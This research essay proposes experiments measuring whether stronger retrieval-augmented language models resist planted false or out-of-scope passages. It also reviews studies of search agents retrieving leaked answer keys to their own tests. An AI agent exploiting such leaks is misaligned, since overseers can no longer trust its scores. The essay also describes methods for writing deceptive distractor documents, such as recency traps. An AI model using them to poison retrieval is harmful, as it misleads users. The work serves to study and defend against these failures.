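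Reading each passage in isolation may increase errors from out-of-scope passages, because the model can't compare them with the gold passage. That comparison almost eliminated such errors in tests by Wang and colleagues. If a search for the 2015 wage returns one page for 2015 and several for 2016, the system could choose the 2016 figure because more pages give it.

Voting helps the system answer correctly as well as abstain, because a false passage that loses the vote doesn't stop the system from answering. The system can abstain when the margin is too small, but then it loses some right answers. Voting requires a separate model call for every passage.

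The method fails when no single passage contains the answer. For example, if the question is where a film's director was born, one page might name the director and another might give that person's birthplace. A model that reads either page alone can't answer, so it abstains on both. A single false page that directly states the birthplace of the film's director then supplies the only vote and determines the answer.

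A system could instead split the question in two, vote on the director's name, search for that person and vote again on the birthplace. The model must be able to split the question correctly, so the safeguard again depends partly on general ability. The guarantee for the second vote also covers only the passages that the second search returns. If the first vote picks the wrong director, the second may unanimously return that person's birthplace.

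## Experiments that would show the net effect of capability gains

A safeguard such as ReliableRAG works better with more capable models, so one upgrade can change a system's ability, its safeguards and its exposure to distractors at once. Most existing experiments mix several changes, but to find the net effect, an experiment has to make each change separately and then all of them together.

Zhan and colleagues found that newer models gave fewer wrong verdicts on claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. The newer models may be better at weighing evidence, or they may have seen more of the fact checks in training, since newer models have usually learned from newer data.

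A stronger retriever usually finds more gold passages and also returns different near misses. Chen and colleagues' results from swapping retrievers combine the two effects. *UTILMEM* separates them by including all the necessary records in every prompt. Answers still got steadily worse as the researchers added other records.

Longer reasoning may be a symptom of confusion, and a search agent that reasons longer also searches more. Chen and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at different effort settings with the same dense retriever. From low to high effort, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%, but the average number of searches also rose from 1.9 to 23.9, and the share of evidence documents found rose from 17.4% to 49.3%. Much of the accuracy gain may therefore come from finding more evidence.

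### Leaked answers and remembered answers

An agent with web access can sometimes find the test it is taking. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports which pages three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved while answering public test questions. For about 3% of questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which would change a total score by about half a point. But they detected leaks by looking for the test's name in Hugging Face addresses, so they would have missed copies elsewhere.

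Agents can find more of the answers to older tests online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that an agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set. Developers can limit the effect on scores by checking for leaks. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 more cases of its agents reaching an answer by unintended means. When it removed the leaks and reran the questions, eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

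Even small leaks of the answer key matter when an experiment is meant to detect a small difference, because an agent that finds the key can ignore any distractor. Suppose a stronger agent finds the key for 3% of questions and a weaker one never does. If the stronger agent would otherwise have got 60% of those questions wrong, the leak adds 1.8 points to its accuracy under distractors, and the researchers would mistake this gain for robustness.

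Memory is a larger problem. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined how much agents rely on it in BrowseComp, a set of hard browsing questions. Without tools, one open model correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. More than half of the agents' search queries came from ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page, so the agents were often using the web to confirm a guess.

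The researchers then removed every document that supported the answer from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only hard negatives and irrelevant documents. Six open models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 2026, averaged 26.1% without tools and 6.2% when they searched this collection, and all six did worse with search. This is close to a distractor test of recent models, but the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong, so the scores don't show how many agents were misled and how many correctly reported finding no support.

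To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of them without searching. With search, 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 28% and 43%, an average of 29 points below their BrowseComp scores. People solved about 30% of both the new questions and the BrowseComp questions, so the new ones probably aren't much harder. The models' ranking changed less than their scores (rank correlation 0.74), although DeepSeek v3.2 moved from last to sixth.

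### The core experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors. This one has two retrievers, two reader models, two reasoning budgets and three passage conditions, which makes 24 combinations:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Retriever | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B or Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
| Reader model | gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b |
| Reasoning budget | Low or high effort |
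| Planted passage | Neutral, out-of-scope or false |

The two readers come from one family and one release, so their training data should differ less than those of an old and a new model. They date from 2025 but are open, so any laboratory could run them. A frontier version could use two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The experiment would run as follows:

1. Researchers write questions about recent or invented facts and discard any that either reader can answer without documents.
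2. For each question they write a gold passage, an out-of-scope passage, a false passage and a neutral passage on the same topic that suggests no answer. The out-of-scope and false passages support the same wrong answer, like the matched passages that Wang and colleagues wrote for *MISLEADQA*.
3. They make three copies of a fixed document collection. All three contain the gold passages, but each adds a different kind of planted passage.
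4. Each retriever searches each copy and returns five passages per question. The researchers save these lists.
5. Each reader answers from the saved lists at each budget, without searching again.
6. The researchers record whether the answer is correct, the planted wrong one, another wrong one or an abstention, along with the reader's stated confidence.

The neutral passage is there because adding any text can lower accuracy. The saved lists ensure that a reader at high effort gets the same pages as one at low effort. The planted passages should also have similar dates and sources. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) found that hiding the sources' web addresses lowered accuracy by about 9 points, so models rely heavily on such signals. One kind of distractor isn't enough, because in the same experiments outdated passages alone lowered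 accuracy by about 6 points, while more varied sets lowered it by between 15 and 37.

With these lists, the damage depends on how often the planted passage gets into the top five and on its effect once there. *Sieve and Sage* includes a simple check of how often distractors get in, in which the researchers ranked theirs together with ordinary search results. To isolate the effect of the planted passage, the experimenters should repeat the test with both it and the gold passage forced into every list, in random positions. Shah and Ozgur also controlled the rank, but always put their false article first.

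A trial run should confirm which retriever is stronger on the chosen collection. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, BM25 did better than Qwen3-Embedding-8B when the agent searched short passages and could open the full documents, the reverse of the usual result on whole documents. A second setting for the number of retrieved passages would also be worth testing, because *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found the largest gains from better retrieval only when the reader received more passages.

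The trial run should also check how difficult the questions are. On BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-20b at low effort with BM25 answered only 4.1% of questions correctly, so distractors could lower its accuracy by at most 4.1 percentage points. Using questions that every combination answers correctly about half the time without distractors would avoid this problem.

Questions about recent facts are realistic, but they stop being useful once a new model has trained on those facts. Questions about invented facts last longer. *CRiT-QA* (2026) builds chains of altered facts alongside parallel chains that lead to a wrong answer. But altering real facts puts a well-informed model at a disadvantage because its memory contradicts the gold passage, so invented people and places would be fairer. With either recent or invented facts, the readers can't draw on memory, which is one of the safeguards the protection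 view relies on, so a smaller second set should cover older facts that both readers know.

### The main outcome

Let D, the damage, stand for the points a system loses to distractors. The main outcome is the change in damage between the weaker and the stronger system, which statisticians call an interaction:

I = D(stronger) − D(weaker)

If I is negative, the stronger system loses less. If both systems meet distractors equally often, the formula for overall reliability gives:

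ΔR = ΔA0 − e·I

If the stronger system leads by 10 points on clean questions (ΔA0) and the exposure rate is 50%, the upgrade is harmful only if *I* exceeds 20 points. The experimenters therefore need to report both ΔA0 and *I*.

Comparing the weakest and strongest of the eight systems shows the effect of upgrading the retriever, reader and budget together, and the other six systems help to explain that effect. For example, the retriever's effect on damage is the average change in damage from switching to the better retriever, across all four combinations of reader and budget. If a better retriever hurts only the smaller reader, the four separate comparisons will show that.

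### How many questions it needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near 50%, the variance is 0.25/n. The interaction combines four accuracies (two systems, each with and without the distractor). If each comes from a separate group of questions, the variances add up:

variance of I = 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n

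The standard error of I is therefore 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For an interaction of 5 points, that means:

n = (2.80 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100 questions per group

Using a separate set of questions for each of the four conditions would take about 12,500 questions in total. Using the same questions in every condition takes far fewer, because some questions are hard for every system and that shared difficulty cancels out when one condition's scores are subtracted from another's. If ρ is the correlation between any two conditions' scores on the same question, the total falls to about 3,100 × (1 − ρ), or about 1,600 questions when ρ = 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for nearly all tests of this kind, because they add precision without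 requiring more questions.

The requirement rises to about 1,900 paired questions because out-of-scope and false passages each have their own interaction and testing two main outcomes calls for a stricter threshold. Over 24 combinations, this makes 45,600 answers, close to the 46,032 that Wang and colleagues collected for *MISLEADQA*, although those were single letters and cost much less to generate. Repeating the test with forced lists would double the number of answers.

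Existing question sets are too small to detect a 5-point interaction reliably. With the same correlation, an interaction would have to be about 7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected with the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, and about 11 points with the 335 questions of LiveBrowseComp.

Related questions reduce precision further. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after allowing for questions that shared a text. Offsetting an increase that large takes nine times as many questions. The 959 questions in *MISLEADQA* form only 489 independent clusters, partly because many concern the same state's minimum wage. Writing one question per fact would be better. Asking each question several times also helps, because a reasoning model's answers can vary between attempts.

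### Distractors from a writer as strong as the reader

The core experiment uses the same distractors for every system, but people who want to mislead can upgrade their models too. An extension would have a weaker and a stronger model write the false passages and test both readers on both sets. These are invented accuracies under distractors:

| | Weaker writer | Stronger writer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker reader | 60% | 50% |
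| Stronger reader | 75% | 62% |

When the weaker writer produces the distractor passages, upgrading the reader raises accuracy by 15 points, from 60% to 75%. When the writer improves too, accuracy rises only to 62%. A test with fixed distractors would therefore greatly overstate how much the upgrade protects users.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) provides some evidence that models are already good at writing misleading distractors. In a multiple-choice test about videos, each of the two wrong answers written by a model attracted about 39% of the errors, while the one written by a human expert attracted 22%. These were answer options, not documents, so the result may not carry over. In some runs, the model that writes the distractors should come from a different family than the models that read them, in case models treat text in their own style differently.

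*Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) describes a usable method for making distractors. A model writes a near-copy of a real document, changing at least one key fact but leaving a clue to the deception. One type, the recency trap, is a later repost that claims to update an official announcement and gives a different figure. A careful reader can reject it because the official source has more authority. The researchers discard documents that only share a topic with the original. Without such rules, a stronger model might write passages that nobody could identify as false, and the test would no longer measure the reader's judgement.

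### Estimating exposure from real queries

Laboratory experiments can measure the damage distractors do, but not how often users encounter them. To estimate e, researchers would need a random sample of real queries, collected with users' consent, and the pages each system retrieved. People who haven't seen the system's answer would determine the correct answer from primary sources and mark any retrieved passage that supports a different one. The researchers would then remove the marked passages and rerun the system several times. If its answers usually change from wrong to right, the removed passages were effective distractors.

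With 1,000 queries and an exposure rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. The laboratory results determine whether that is precise enough. If they show that the stronger system becomes less reliable than the weaker one only above an exposure rate of 30%, an estimate of 10% is enough to conclude that the stronger system is more reliable. However, the sample would contain only about 100 exposed queries, too few to compare accuracy under distractors precisely. Researchers should estimate the exposure rate e separately for each system, since a better retriever may change it.

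### A trial that scores people's decisions

Users may accept more errors from a system that is usually right, so the last extension would measure users' decisions. A randomised trial would give some people the weaker system, some the stronger one and some an ordinary search engine. Each person would make 20 decisions, such as what wage to enter on a payslip, and earn money for correct ones. The trial should use the systems' real errors at a realistic rate, because people may react differently to a system that researchers have made wrong half the time.

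Suppose people decide correctly about 80% of the time, and the correlation between the same person's results is 0.1. Detecting a 5-point difference between two systems would take about 146 people per group. If the stronger system is wrong on 5% of questions, its group would see only about 146 errors, and the estimated share of those errors that people catch would have a margin of error of around 8 points. A trial that also had to explain the difference would need to be several times larger.

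### Results that would decide between the views

A view can be right about reasoning upgrades but wrong about retrieval upgrades, so each pattern applies to one upgrade at a time. To show that damage hasn't changed, the whole 95% confidence interval for I should lie between −5 and +5 points, because an interval that includes zero could also include large effects.

| Result | Supports | Counts against |
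|---|---|---|
| A1 rises, and damage shrinks or doesn't change | Capability protects | Capability exposes |
| A0 rises but A1 falls | Capability exposes | Capability protects |
| Damage grows but A1 still rises | Protection in overall reliability, exposure in points lost | The claim that greater fragility makes a system less reliable |
| At equal recall, the stronger retriever returns the planted passage more often | Exposure through retrieval | Protection through retrieval |
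| Models with the same A0 differ by 20 points in A1, and robustness training closes the gap without changing A0 | Robustness is separate | The claim that A0 predicts A1 |
| Across many model families, higher A0 goes with higher A1, with little variation left over | Capability protects | Robustness is separate |
| The gain in A1 disappears when the writer improves with the reader | Exposure to deliberate deception | Protection against deliberate deception |
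| R rises, but people make more wrong decisions | None of the three, since the harm comes from misplaced trust | The claim that a more reliable system leaves users better off |

The core experiment can't properly test the separation view because both readers come from one family. A proper test requires models from several families with similar clean accuracy, or one model with and without robustness training.

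### What researchers have already run

Chen and colleagues have already run much of the part of this experiment that has no planted distractors. They tested two sizes of gpt-oss at three effort levels with two retrievers, and the better retriever raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points at every combination of model size and effort level. *MISLEADQA* supplies the matched passages but involves no retriever and no test-time reasoning. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a larger factorial test, with 122 configurations and 56 queries, but its main outcome was faithfulness, meaning how well the retrieved text supports the answer. An answer of $10.00 taken from a false page is fully faithful, so that test can't measure the harm distractors do.

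Fixed collections also work with newer models. *CORE* ran GPT-5.4 on a collection of 553 million documents. Cost is a more likely obstacle. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because testing one such model could cost nearly $900.

The closest test of 2026 frontier models is *CAVEAT* (2026), in which shopping agents had to choose the best product while being steered towards worse ones. At low effort, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 succeeded in 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of cases. At high effort, the largest reached 90.0%. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, but did not improve further at high effort. These results favour the protection view on both size and reasoning, and the differences are too large to be noise even if each figure rests on only 60 cases, as the percentages suggest.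 The models still did worse than they did on the same decisions without steering. However, the test used sales pressure rather than false documents, and it had no retriever to vary.

No published experiment appears to have varied the retriever, reader and reasoning budget in combination, using matched distractors, with models from any year. There also appears to be no published estimate of e with a frontier model as the reader, and no published randomised trial in which a system's errors come from genuine pages that support the wrong answer.
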